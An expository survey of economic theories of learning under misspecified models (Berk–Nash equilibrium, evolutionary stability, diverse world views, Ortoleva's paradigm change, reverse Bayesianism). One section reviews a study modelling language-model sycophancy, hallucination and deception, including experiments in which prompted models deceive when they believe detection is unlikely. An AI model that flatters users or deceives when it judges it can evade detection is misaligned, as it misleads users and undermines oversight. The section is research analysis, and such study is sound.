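*Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) extended Ellsberg's experiment to include compound lotteries with known odds, and found that people's attitudes to these lotteries were tightly associated with their attitudes to ambiguity. The subjects fell into three main groups. One group reduced compound lotteries and was neutral towards ambiguity, as expected utility requires. In each of the other two, the two attitudes were related in a different way, matching a different theory. The results suggest that much of what looks like caution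 about an unknown law is a reaction to two-stage gambles in general, which would make it harder to infer second-order beliefs from single bets.

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not neutral towards ambiguity. The second result is more telling because these subjects handled known odds correctly and still treated unknown odds differently. They all came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample, so simple confusion is an unlikely explanation.

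The same experiments show why an observer should vary the odds. In their first study, Abdellaoui and colleagues had 94 subjects value gambles with winning probabilities of 1/12, 1/2 and 11/12. For simple one-stage gambles, the average risk premium (the expected value of a gamble minus the sure sum the subject considered equally good) was −5.75 at the lowest probability, 2.35 at one half and 8.09 at the highest. On average, then, subjects valued long shots above their expected value and near-certainties below it. Aversion to compound gambles also grew as the overall chance of winning rose. An observer should therefore compare a person's price for a bet on an unknown coin with the same person's price for a known gamble at similar odds. Otherwise, these habits will look like beliefs about the coin's bias.

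*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), a later experiment with students and policymakers, separated known from unknown odds in the upper stage of a gamble. Attitudes to ambiguity and to two-stage uncertainty were again closely related, but the relation was much stronger when subjects had to judge the upper-stage odds themselves than when they knew them. Most subjects reduced compound lotteries with known odds, as long as the probabilities were simple enough. Such people would probably pay the full 50 cents once they knew that a fair draw had picked the coin. If they paid less before knowing this, the price difference would measure how they respond to not knowing which law applies. An observer would still have to separate their belief about the law from their dislike of being unsure.

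## How a seller learns inside a mistaken model of demand

The observers in the coin example tried to infer a person's beliefs about the bias from her bets. Economists can also start by specifying the world models an agent considers, then derive what the agent will come to believe and do, and compare the result with how people behave. This lets them study an agent whose world models are all false, such as a seller who is sure that demand follows one of several curves when it follows none of them.

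Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, analysed a seller of this kind. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, used a numerical version of a similar problem as the first example in a general theory.

### Two prices and a set of wrong lines

The seller charges either $2 or $10 each day and has no costs. On average she sells 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, so the low price brings in $68 a day and the high price $20. Sales vary randomly from day to day, so she can't infer these averages from a single day.

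The seller believes that average sales fall along a straight line, *a* − *bx*, where *x* is the price. She considers every line with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The only line that passes through both true averages is 42 − 4*x*, which isn't in her set, so her model is misspecified. All her lines are too shallow, so they understate how much average sales fall when the price rises.

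Suppose she charges $10 every day. She learns that she sells about 2 units a day at that price, which fits several of her lines exactly, from 33 − 3.1*x* to 37 − 3.5*x*. All of these lines predict between 26.8 and 30 sales at $2, which would bring in at least $53.60 a day. That is more than the $20 or so she makes at $10, so she cuts the price.

Suppose she charges $2 every day and finds that she sells about 34 units. Only one of her demand lines, 40 − 3*x*, fits, and it predicts 10 sales at $10, or $100 a day. So she raises the price again. After a long run at either price, she decides to try the other. Nyarko's seller has the same problem, and Esponda and Pouzo report that no single price is a steady state for him.

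Because she remembers all her past sales, she charges $2 far more often than $10. A day at $10 is so disappointing that it takes many days at $2 to make the high price look attractive again. The mix settles at $2 on 35 days out of 36. The line that best fits those sales, 40 − (10/3)*x*, predicts $66.67 a day at either price, so she is indifferent. If $10 days become rarer than one in 36, a shallower line fits best and she charges $10, while if they become more common, a steeper line fits best and she charges $2.

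She can't detect the error from her average earnings, which are $66.67 a day, as the line predicts. The low price earns slightly more than she expects and the high price far less, and these differences cancel out on average. She would see the error if she looked at the $10 days separately, since they bring in $20 each. But she uses Bayes' rule only to compare the lines in her set with one another.

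### Where beliefs settle when every model is false

To say that one false line "fits best", we need a measure of fit. The forecaster who was evenly split between a 90% law and a 10% law shows which measure applies. Suppose each day has a 60% chance of rain, independent of the other days. Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% law by 9, and each dry day divides them by 9. After 30 days, 18 of them wet and 12 dry, the odds are 9⁶ to 1, or 531,441 to 1. She is now almost certain of the 90% law, which is wrong, and puts the chance of rain tomorrow at about 90%.

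The measure that explains this is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the outcome is in truth than under the model. Then average those logarithms, using the true probabilities as weights. If *q*(*y*) is the true probability of outcome *y* and *m*(*y*) is its probability under the model, the divergence is

D(*q* ‖ *m*) = Σ *q*(*y*) · ln[*q*(*y*)/*m*(*y*)], summed over all outcomes *y*.

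The divergence is zero if the model gives every outcome its true probability and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. If the true chance of rain is 60%, the divergence is 0.31 for a model that puts the chance at 90% and 0.75 for one that puts it at 10%.

The difference between those two numbers, 0.44, is the average amount by which each day's weather raises the logarithm of the forecaster's odds. By the law of large numbers, the total after *t* days is close to 0.44*t*, so the odds grow exponentially. The statistician R. H. Berk proved the general result in 1966. When observations come independently from one distribution and no model in the set is true, a Bayesian ends up with nearly all the weight on the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. When a model in the set is true, the smallest divergence is zero, so the Bayesian converges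 to the truth, as Savage described.

Berk's result doesn't guarantee that beliefs settle on one model, because two models can fit the truth equally well. Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads. Each head multiplies her odds on 75% by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. She will become nearly certain of one bias, later nearly certain of the other, and keep switching for as long as she watches.

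The weather doesn't depend on the forecaster, but the seller's own prices determine what data she gets. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) identifies this as the difference between Berk's setting and the one Nyarko studied. Esponda and Pouzo deal with it by weighting the divergence at each price by how often the seller charges that price. If σ(*x*) is the share of days at price *x*, the misfit of a line θ is

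K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(*x*) · D(true sales at *x* ‖ sales at *x* according to θ), summed over prices *x*.

In their example, daily sales follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the divergence at each price is half the squared gap between true and predicted average sales. The misfit of four lines then depends on the seller's prices as follows:

| Line | Predicted sales at $2 and $10 | Misfit if she always charges $2 | Misfit if she always charges $10 | Misfit if she charges $10 one day in 36 |
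|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 3*x* | 34 and 10 | 0 | 32 | 0.89 |
| 37 − 3.5*x* | 30 and 2 | 8 | 0 | 7.78 |
| 40 − (10/3)*x* | 33.3 and 6.7 | 0.22 | 10.89 | 0.52 |
| 42 − 4*x* (true, not considered) | 34 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, every player chooses the best action given correct beliefs about what the others do. Esponda and Pouzo keep the requirement that choices be optimal but replace correct beliefs with best-fitting ones. To check whether a pattern of behaviour is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* for one agent:

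1. Fix the true probability of each outcome under each action, and the set of world models the agent considers.
2. Suppose the agent takes the actions with some frequencies σ.
3. Find the world models in the set with the smallest misfit K(σ, θ).
4. Look for a belief that puts all its weight on those models and makes every action the agent takes an optimal one.

If there is such a belief, σ is an equilibrium. The seller's only equilibrium is to charge $2 on 35 days out of 36. With several players, the same check applies to each, and the other players' behaviour counts as part of the true process.

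Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many actions and outcomes, if the set of world models meets some technical conditions. One of these excludes a set in which every model rules out something that can happen. They also show that if people keep updating by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but this result doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle down. For this result, they add small random shocks to payoffs, so that a seller who is almost indifferent between two prices will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

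Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, study behaviour that never settles. They call a set of actions self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data produced by actions in the set. The seller's two prices form such a set, because data from $2 days justify charging $10 and data from $10 days justify charging $2. An action is *Berk-Nash rationalizable* if it belongs to the largest self-justified set. They prove that every action a learner keeps returning to is in that set.

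An agent with a misspecified model can still make the best choice. In another of the 2014 examples, a worker faces a progressive tax but doesn't realise that the marginal rate (the tax on the next dollar) rises with income. Suppose that the tax on *x* thousand dollars of income is *x*²/200 thousand, and that the effort of earning it is as bad for her as losing the same amount again. Her best choice is to earn $50,000. If she thinks tax is a fixed share of income, she mistakes her average rate for her marginal rate and earns $66,667. If she thinks instead that tax is an unknown fixed amount plus a fixed share of income, she learns the correct marginal rate at her income and earns $50,000.

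In the second case she chooses the same income as someone who knows the tax code. Her mistake would show only in a new situation. If an employer offered her $100,000, she would expect to owe about $37,500 in tax but would actually owe $50,000.

### The modeller chooses the set

Esponda and Pouzo chose the limits on the seller's lines, 33 to 40 and 3 to 3.5, rather than deriving them from her prices. Their theory takes the set of world models as given and derives everything else. It therefore assumes the seller's meta-level belief, whereas the studies of ambiguity tried to infer such beliefs.

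In return, the modeller can predict what the same mistake would lead people to believe in other settings. For example, suppose an instructor criticises students who do badly and praises those who do well. Unusual performances tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever she says, but she doesn't allow for this, so she concludes from experience that criticism helps and praise does harm. Esponda and Pouzo think it is safer for a modeller to assume the underlying mistake, and work out what someone who makes it would come to believe in each setting, than to assume the instructor's conclusion directly. They warn that carrying her conclusion over to other settings may lead to errors.

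But the assumption is hard to check against behaviour, because three different sellers could all charge $2 on 35 days out of 36. One is the learner described above. Another has never considered any line but 40 − (10/3)*x*, so she is indifferent between the prices and may mix them in any proportion. The third knows the true demand and tries $10 once every 36 days to see if anything has changed. An observer would need a change in the market to tell them apart. If average sales at $10 rose to 8 units, the learner and the tester would eventually move to $10, but the seller with only one line would have no reason to.

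Esponda and Pouzo (2026) give two broad reasons why people hold wrong models. Biases such as overconfidence distort how people form beliefs, or people deliberately simplify a world too complicated to represent. Either could explain why a seller considers only shallow demand lines, but the modeller still has to decide where the seller's set of lines ends.

### When a false model survives competition

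One way to narrow the choice is to ask which false models would last. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) uses an evolutionary model in which each generation updates its beliefs using data from the previous one, and world models that lead to better actions become more common. Occasionally some people adopt a different world model. The paper shows that the new model can fail to take over even if it fits the data better, because a better fit doesn't always lead to better actions.

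Suppose, for example, that every seller in a town is certain that demand is 37 − 3.5*x*. They expect 30 sales at $2 and 2 at $10, so they charge $2. That is the best price, although they actually sell 34 at $2. A few newcomers also consider 40 − 3*x*, which fits the town's data perfectly because all the data come from days when the price was $2. They therefore expect to earn $100 a day at $10, and they raise their prices. They earn $20 a day while their neighbours earn $68, so the better-fitting model dies out.

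Fudenberg and Lanzani characterise which steady states can resist a switch to a slightly different model, and which can resist a switch to one that drops a whole restriction, such as the assumption that two things are independent. In their setting, each person's payoff depends only on that person's own choices. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) lets payoffs also depend on how other people respond. A lone seller can't earn more by being wrong about demand than by knowing it, but a seller with competitors sometimes can.

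Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and have no costs. If both understand this, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm thinks its own output lowers the price only half as much as it really does, and estimates everything else from experience. That firm expands to 6 units, its rival cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. The mistaken firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. The mistaken firm sees nothing to correct, because with a suitable estimate of demand its false model predicts the price exactly.

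If successful models spread, this one will. Two firms that both make the mistake earn 11.52 each, which is more than the 9 that a well-informed firm earns against a mistaken one. But it is less than the 16 they would each have earned if neither had been wrong. An earlier version of the work, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), describes settings where the correct model is not stable against certain false ones. It also points out a limit of the approach, which can show whether a mistake will last but not which mistakes people make to begin with. Some may be so obvious that nobody adopts them. (People can also drop one model for a rival during their own lives, and Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies which false models last in that case.)

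### Caution about the whole set

The seller never suspects that all her lines are wrong. The decision makers in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* do, and they guard against it when they choose. They value an act *f* by imagining distributions outside their set of models *M*, while treating a distribution as less of a threat the further it is from the set:

V(*f*) = min over *p* of [ Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) + λ · min over *m* in *M* of D(*p* ‖ *m*) ]

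The first term is the expected utility of the act under a distribution *p*, which need not belong to *M*. The second is a penalty for the distance between *p* and the nearest model in *M*, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large λ means the person trusts *M*. As λ grows without limit, only the models in *M* count, and the rule becomes the worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

A seller has charged $2 for years and now takes only the line 40 − 3*x* seriously. Without caution, she would switch to $10, expecting $100 instead of $68. If sales follow a bell curve and her utility is measured in dollars, the formula lowers the value of a price *x* by *x*²/(2λ). When λ is 1, the value of charging $2 falls from 68 to 66 and that of charging $10 falls from 100 to 50. She stays at $2, which is the right price, though she has learned nothing new about demand. If the line were true, the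 same caution would cost her $32 a day. When λ is 10, she still tries $10.

An observer who sees her keep her price at $2 can't tell whether she thinks charging $10 would bring in $20, or thinks it would bring in $100 but doesn't trust the estimate. The observer needs to know λ to tell these apart, just as separating belief from ambiguity aversion in the coin example required knowing φ.

### A language model as the seller

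In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use Berk–Nash rationalizability to explain why some kinds of bad behaviour in language models survive training. One is *sycophancy*, in which a system agrees with users who are wrong. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, and Xu and colleagues argue that a system can end up with a mistaken model of what raters reward.

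In their set-up, a user states a false belief, and the system either agrees or honestly corrects the user, then gets a reward of 1 or 0. The true probability of a reward of 1 is *p*S for agreeing and *p*H for correcting. The system has only world models with a single number θ, in which agreeing is rewarded with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent a world where raters like both answers, or neither.

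If the system agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is

θ* = π · *p*S + (1 − π) · (1 − *p*H).

The system prefers to agree when θ* is above one half. Suppose that raters reward agreement 60% of the time and honesty 80% of the time. A system that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, infers that honesty would be rewarded only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. A system that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. Both behaviors are equilibria, although raters reward honesty more often.

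If agreement is rewarded 20% of the time and honesty 40%, the system behaves like the seller. When it agrees, it observes the 20% rate and infers that honesty would be rewarded 80% of the time. It switches to honesty, observes the 40% rate, infers 60% for agreement, and switches back. Xu and colleagues say this case has no equilibrium, meaning none where the system sticks to one answer. A mixed equilibrium does exist, in which the system agrees a quarter of the time.

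Honesty is the only rationalizable action when its chance of reward is above one half and agreement's is below one half. A system with correct beliefs about these chances would be honest whenever honesty was more likely to be rewarded than agreement. The same mathematics applies to *hallucination*, the confident statement of falsehoods, if "agreeing" is replaced with "fluent but false".

Xu and colleagues use a different set-up for higher-stakes deception. The system chooses between an honest action with a certain payoff and a deceptive one with a higher payoff if undetected and a much lower one if detected. Each world model is a probability of detection, and the system can only consider values within some interval. In their experiment, the payoffs are 10 for honesty, 100 for undetected deception and −100 for detected deception, so deception has the higher expected payoff only if the probability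 of detection is below 45%.

Suppose the true chance of detection is 70%. If the system's interval runs from 0 to 10%, the best-fitting value is 10%, and the system keeps deceiving however often it fails. If the interval lies above 45%, the system is always honest. If the interval contains 45%, honesty is an equilibrium but deception remains rationalizable, because a system that never deceives never tests an optimistic guess about detection.

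Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on what a system can believe than on the size of its rewards. They recommend designing its possible beliefs so that unsafe actions never look worthwhile, for example by adding a separate component that can't report a risk below a certain level. But in their model, the 45% threshold comes from the payoffs. If the penalty for detection were −10,000, the threshold would be about 0.9%, and a system that believed the risk was 10% would be honest. They prove only that the exact chance of detection doesn't matter when the payoffs are fixed and honesty is the better choice.

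### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested both set-ups on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini-2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They report over 30,000 trials and more than 1.5 million interactions. They did not train the models. The prompt included the ten most recent actions and rewards, which they treated as the model's evidence, citing research that compares learning from a prompt to Bayesian updating.

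In the sycophancy experiment, Xu and colleagues instructed each system to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the history to see what earned rewards. They varied the chances of reward for honesty and for agreement over a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point, and measured behaviour over the last ten steps of each run. When honesty usually earned a reward and agreement usually didn't, the typical rate of agreement was close to zero for all six systems. When the rewards were reversed, the systems agreed almost all the time. When both chances were high, results varied widely between runs, and when both were low, the systems switched answers most often.

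The theory predicts this pattern, but so do other explanations. An agent with a separate, correctly specified estimate for each answer can also get stuck. If it has agreed ten times and earned six rewards, its ten-step record contains nothing about honesty, and it will go on agreeing if its default guess for honesty is below 60%. The switching doesn't require a world model. An agent that simply repeats an answer after a reward and changes it after a failure will switch most when rewards are rare for both answers. With chances of 20% and 40%, it changes its answer about 69% of the time. This rule also ranks the two clear-cut cases correctly, though its rates would be less extreme.

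The proposed world model differs in that bad results from agreeing should raise the system's estimate of the score for honesty, even if it has never tried honesty. An experimenter could test this by showing a system ten poorly rewarded agreements and asking it to predict the score for a correction. For this experiment, Xu and colleagues measure only what the system did, using its rates of agreement and switching.

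In the deception experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the true chance of detection from 0 to 100% in ten-point increments, again with ten runs of 50 steps. They gave each system one of three prompts. In the overconfident prompt, they put the risk of detection below 10% and wrote that the system rarely updated this belief, even after failures. In the pessimistic prompt, they put the risk above 90%. In the third, they told the system to use the observed frequency of detection but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

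The systems chose deception nearly every time with the overconfident prompt, even when detection was certain, and almost never with the pessimistic prompt, even when detection was impossible. With the third prompt, they chose it at intermediate rates that fell as the true risk rose but often stayed above zero past the 45% threshold.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that a system's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe. But the prompts contained those beliefs, and one prompt also included an instruction not to change the estimate in response to evidence. A system that follows instructions would behave this way whatever it had otherwise learned about the risk. The prompts also changed the system's goals. The pessimistic prompt made safety its highest priority, and the overconfident prompt gave it the role of someone whose job is to break into systems. An observer therefore can't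 tell how much of the difference in behavior comes from the stated risks, just as an observer couldn't infer the clerk's and the cyclist's probabilities from their bets on rain.

The third prompt comes closest to testing learning, because the system had to work out the risk itself, within limits. But the prompt's record covers only ten steps, which may explain some of the result. After ten honest choices in a row, the prompt no longer shows any past detections, so the system has no observed frequency of detection to use and may try deception again. Berk's result and the theorems that extend it, by contrast, concern a record that keeps growing.

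These experiments show that language models can behave as Berk–Nash learners would, which supports at most an as-if belief. They don't show which world models the systems consider. Xu and colleagues propose defining a system as safe if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe, but applying this definition requires the system's full set of world models. Esponda and Pouzo could specify that set for the seller because she is a hypothetical agent, but nobody has such a list for a trained language model.

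A stronger experiment would change the payoffs but keep the stated risk the same. Suppose a prompt gives the chance of detection as exactly 10%, which makes deception worth 80 on average. If the experimenter raised the payoff for honesty from 10 to 90, a system using the estimate to maximise its payoff should become honest, while one only playing the role of an attacker might not. Researchers could also train the estimate into the system instead of writing it in the prompt, and see whether it affected choices in situations the training never mentioned.

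## Observers who explain the same data with different models

The seller learned only from her own sales. People also learn from one another, so someone with a mistaken model might do better by listening to people with different ones. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior can't disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge between them, even if they have seen different evidence. But the theorem assumes that both have the same complete list of states. In *Learning under Diverse World Views*, Mailath and Samuelson (2020) asked what happens when each person leaves out different things.

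### Three causes of a flood

Mailath and Samuelson describe the world as a possibly infinite list of variables. A state of the world gives the value of every variable. A person's *model* is the set of variables she thinks matter for some event. Her *theory* gives the event a probability for each combination of values of those variables. A model and its theory together make up a world model. They assume that each probability equals how often the event happens when the variables take those values, as if she had an unlimited record of the past but looked only at the variables in her model.

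Suppose a river floods in April if at least two of three conditions hold: deep snow, heavy rain and wet soil. Each occurs in half of all years, independently of the others. A mountain guide thinks only snow and rain matter. From the record, he knows that the river always floods after deep snow and heavy rain, never floods when both are absent, and floods half the time after just one. A farmer thinks only rain and soil matter, and she has found the same pattern for those two.

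This year the guide has seen the snow but not the rain figures, while the farmer has seen the rain and the soil. They truthfully announce their probabilities of a flood at the same time, revise them, and announce again until neither probability changes.

| Snow | Heavy rain and wet soil | Guide at first | Farmer, throughout | Guide at the end | Flood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | both | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | yes |
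| Deep | only one | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | yes |
| Deep | neither | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | no |
| Light | both | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | yes |
| Light | only one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | no |
| Light | neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | no |

Take a year with deep snow, heavy rain and dry soil. The guide first puts the chance of a flood at 3/4, because he thinks a flood is certain if the rain was heavy and has an even chance if it wasn't. The farmer says 1/2. In past years when she said 1/2, the rain was heavy half the time, so he learns nothing about the rain and stays at 3/4. He can work this out from the record without knowing how she reasons. The farmer can infer from his 3/4 that the snow is deep, but she thinks snow is irrelevant.

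The guide and the farmer stop at probabilities of 3/4 and 1/2, and the river floods. Anyone who thought all three variables mattered would have known from these two announcements alone that it would flood, because the guide's 3/4 means the snow is deep and the farmer's 1/2 means exactly one of the other two conditions holds. Averaging their beliefs doesn't help, because both are below the correct probability of 1.

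Mailath and Samuelson prove that such failures are widespread. Suppose that people's models don't overlap, that together they contain exactly the variables needed to settle the event, that somebody observes each variable, and that every combination of values is possible. Then in some states the probability justified by everyone's combined information lies outside the range of their final beliefs.

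In a year with light snow, heavy rain and wet soil, the farmer is certain of a flood. In this framework nobody is certain and wrong, because the theories match the true frequencies. But the guide raises his probability of a flood only from 1/4 to 1/2, since he treats her certainty only as evidence of heavy rain. If he compared her past announcements with past floods, he would find that she was right whenever she was certain. Mailath and Samuelson assume, however, that he uses the record only to work out the variables in his own model.

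Giving one person more information can also make her announcements less informative to others. In the year of deep snow, heavy rain and dry soil, if the farmer had seen the rain but not the soil, she would have announced a probability of 3/4. The guide would have inferred that the rain was heavy and become certain of a flood. Because the farmer also knows about the soil, the guide can't infer the rain from her announcement. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which better informing one person prevents the other from ever reaching the right probability, and they note that this can happen only when people have different models.

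### When talking leads to agreement

The guide and the farmer would agree if both their models included all three variables. With deep snow and just one of the other conditions, they would again announce 3/4 and 1/2, and then both would move to 1. More generally, a person whose model includes everything anyone has observed ends up believing what someone with the complete model would believe after the same announcements.

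People with different models can agree too. If deep snow always came with wet soil, the two would carry the same information, and the guide and the farmer would make the same predictions. Mailath and Samuelson prove that final beliefs are very likely to be close if the two theories' predictions are correlated closely enough. When the variables are independent, as in the river example, two people are sure to agree only if the variables that one sees and the other ignores make no difference, or if the announcements don't reveal all the information.

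People's beliefs also move closer together as their models grow to include more of the same variables, even if each person keeps some strange variables as well. In a large crowd, the average belief can come close to the truth although each member observes very little. For this to happen, the announcements must reveal the relevant information, and enough members must have the important variables in their models to dominate the average, though they don't need to persuade the others.

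Economists could explain lasting disagreement more simply by assuming that people have different priors, but that assumption could explain almost any pattern of beliefs. In Mailath and Samuelson's framework, people share a prior over the variables their models have in common, which limits how they can disagree.

### What bets reveal about a model

After their last announcements, a ticket that pays $1 if the river floods is worth 75 cents to the guide and 50 cents to the farmer. The farmer would gladly sell it to the guide for 60 cents. If they kept trading after hearing each other's beliefs, an observer could conclude that they disagree about more than the facts, since otherwise, by Aumann's theorem, their beliefs would have converged.

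To find out whether the farmer's model leaves out snow, the observer could wait until the farmer knows the rain and the soil, then ask her price before and after telling her about the snow. If the price stays at 50 cents, her model doesn't include snow, but the observer still can't tell whether she has never thought of it or has considered and dismissed it. The order in which she learns the variables matters when they are correlated. If wet soil usually follows deep snow, a farmer who hasn't seen the soil will change her price on hearing about the snow, even though her model doesn't include snow.

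The evidence Mailath and Samuelson cite comes from forecasts rather than bets. Giacomini, Skreta and Turén studied 75 professional forecasters who predicted US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014 and could revise their predictions. The forecasters appeared to update by Bayes' rule, but with different models, and they stuck to those models when others disagreed. This pattern was weaker in crisis years. The findings fit the theory's main assumption but don't test its predictions about when beliefs converge.

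### Changing models after a surprise

Mailath and Samuelson's agents never change their models. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposed a rule for agents who do. His agent has a second-order belief, which he calls a prior over priors. Each prior on her list is a world model. She follows three steps:

1. Before any news, she adopts the prior with the most weight and makes decisions as if it were true.
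2. When news arrives, she checks how probable it was under the prior she adopted. If the probability is above a threshold ε, she keeps that prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.
3. If the probability is at or below ε, she goes back to her second-order belief and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. She then adopts the prior that now has the most weight, and updates that prior on the news.

Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 80% to a law under which each day has a 10% chance of rain, and 20% to a law under which the chance is 50%. Her threshold is 5%. An ordinary Bayesian with the same weights would average the two laws. Here is what each expects for the next day:

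| News so far | Bayesian's chance of rain | Ortoleva's forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% |
| The first day was wet | 32% | 10% |
| The first two days were wet | 44% | 50% |

After one wet day she keeps the law she adopted, because that day had a probability of 10% under it, which is above the threshold. The Bayesian already gives the 50% law more weight than the 10% law. After a second wet day she reconsiders which law to adopt, because two wet days had a probability of only 1%. The 50% law now has 86% of the weight, and she adopts it as if it were certain. She therefore reacts less than the Bayesian to the first wet day and more to the second.

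Reopening the question doesn't always change the answer. A run of 29 dry days has a probability of 4.7% under the 10% law, which is also below the threshold, so she would go back to her list. But she would choose the 10% law again, because such a run is far less probable under the 50% law.

With a threshold of zero, she uses Bayes' rule to update the prior she adopted unless something happens that the prior gave zero probability. Bayes' rule is undefined in that case, because it would require dividing by zero, but the third step still applies.

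An agent who switches priors in this way can accept trades that together guarantee her a loss. Assume that she values every dollar equally and trades at prices she considers fair. Before the first day, a trader buys from her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $100 if the first three days are all wet. The trader also sells her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $50 if the first two days are wet. If either of those two days is dry, both tickets are worthless and the trader is 40 cents ahead. If both are wet, the trader owes her $50, but she now values the three-day ticket at $50 and will buy it back at that price, so the trader still gains 40 cents.

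Economists call such a set of trades a *Dutch book*. The loss here is small because the agent changes her mind only after an event she had given a 1% chance. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2010) proves more generally that an agent who is almost always Bayesian is exposed only to small Dutch books.

An agent may also benefit from considering fewer models or departing from Bayes' rule. In an earlier version of his paper with the same title, Ortoleva (2010) suggests that considering every model may take too much effort, and cites work showing that people who use complex theories can fit past data too closely and predict worse. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some departures from Bayes' rule outperform it when the agent's models are misspecified.

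### What a switch reveals

Before any news, the forecaster's bets reveal only the prior she has adopted, and she makes the same choices as someone who is certain of the 10% law. An observer can tell them apart only after a surprise, when the forecaster starts to bet as though rain had an even chance.

She kept her prior after news with a 10% probability and dropped it after news with a 1% probability, so her threshold is at least 1% and below 10%. Her second-order belief is harder to infer. Even if the observer knows that she considers only these two laws, any starting weight on the 50% law between about 4% and 50% would produce the same choices in the table. She may also have other priors that no news has yet led her to adopt. Ortoleva shows that neither the weights nor the list of priors is unique, even when the observer knows her preferences after every possible piece of news.

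The rule can still be tested, because Ortoleva proves that it is equivalent to three conditions on choices. First, after any news, the agent must rank acts by expected utility, with the same tastes as before. Second, she must ignore what an act would yield in states that the news has ruled out. Third, her preferences must agree across pieces of news that form a cycle. For example, if learning A would make her sure of B, learning B would make her sure of C, and learning C would make her sure of A, then she must have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C.

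To run such a test, the observer has to know what news the agent received. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, considers an observer who sees an agent's choices but doesn't know what information she has or which models she considers. Almost any sequence of choices is then consistent with Bayes' rule, because a sudden change of belief may be a correct response to something the observer didn't see. The rule only excludes her assigning a positive probability to something she had previously assigned zero.

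Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by supplying the models themselves. In *Weighting Models* (2025), a laboratory study of how people combine several models, the most common rule was to put full weight on the model that best fitted the evidence. That supports Ortoleva's assumption that people adopt one model instead of averaging. But it doesn't show that they wait for a surprise before choosing again, and Ortoleva's agent, unlike people who follow this rule, also considers how plausible each model was to begin with.

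### A possibility that was never on the list

Ortoleva's forecaster has the new law on her list before she needs it, and the old and new laws are about the same two kinds of weather. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) study people who discover something their list of states left out. Economists call these people's condition before the discovery *unawareness*.

In a working-paper version, Karni and Vierø (2010) build the list of states from the acts a person knows she can take and the consequences she knows about. A state specifies what each act would lead to. Suppose a driver can park in the street or in a garage, and knows that a car can end the night wet or dry. She has four states, one of which is "wet in the street, dry in the garage". There are three kinds of discovery:

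- If she learns of a new consequence, such as a tornado wrecking the car, she has three consequences for each of two acts, and four states become nine.
- If she learns of a new act, such as parking under a bridge, each old state splits in two according to whether a car there would be wet or dry, and four states become eight.
- If she learns that an act can have a consequence she had thought impossible for it, such as a car getting wet in the garage, the list stays the same but some states get a positive probability for the first time.

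Karni and Vierø's example of the third kind comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever.

In all three cases, their rule keeps the relative odds of the old states the same. When a new act splits the old states, the rule keeps the odds between the groups of new states that replace them. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain 40%. She then learns about tornadoes, counts them as a third kind of weather, and gives them 10%. Rain and no rain must share the remaining 90% in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so rain gets 54% and no rain 36%. If she later found out that tornadoes couldn't happen there, Bayes' rule would take her back to 60% and 40%. Learning about tornadoes reverses that calculation, which explains the rule's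 name.

The rule doesn't determine the 10%. If she gave tornadoes 30%, rain would get 42% and no rain 28%, and that would be just as acceptable. Karni and Vierø deny that this is a special weakness, because Bayesian theory doesn't determine what prior a person should start with either.

The rule's key assumption is that if two bets pay the same in all the new states, the discovery does not change which one she prefers. Before she hears of tornadoes, the forecaster prefers $10 if it rains to $14 if it stays dry, since the first is worth $6 on average and the second $5.60. If neither bet pays anything in a tornado, she must still prefer the first after she learns of tornadoes. An observer can test this by offering her the same pair of bets before and after the discovery.

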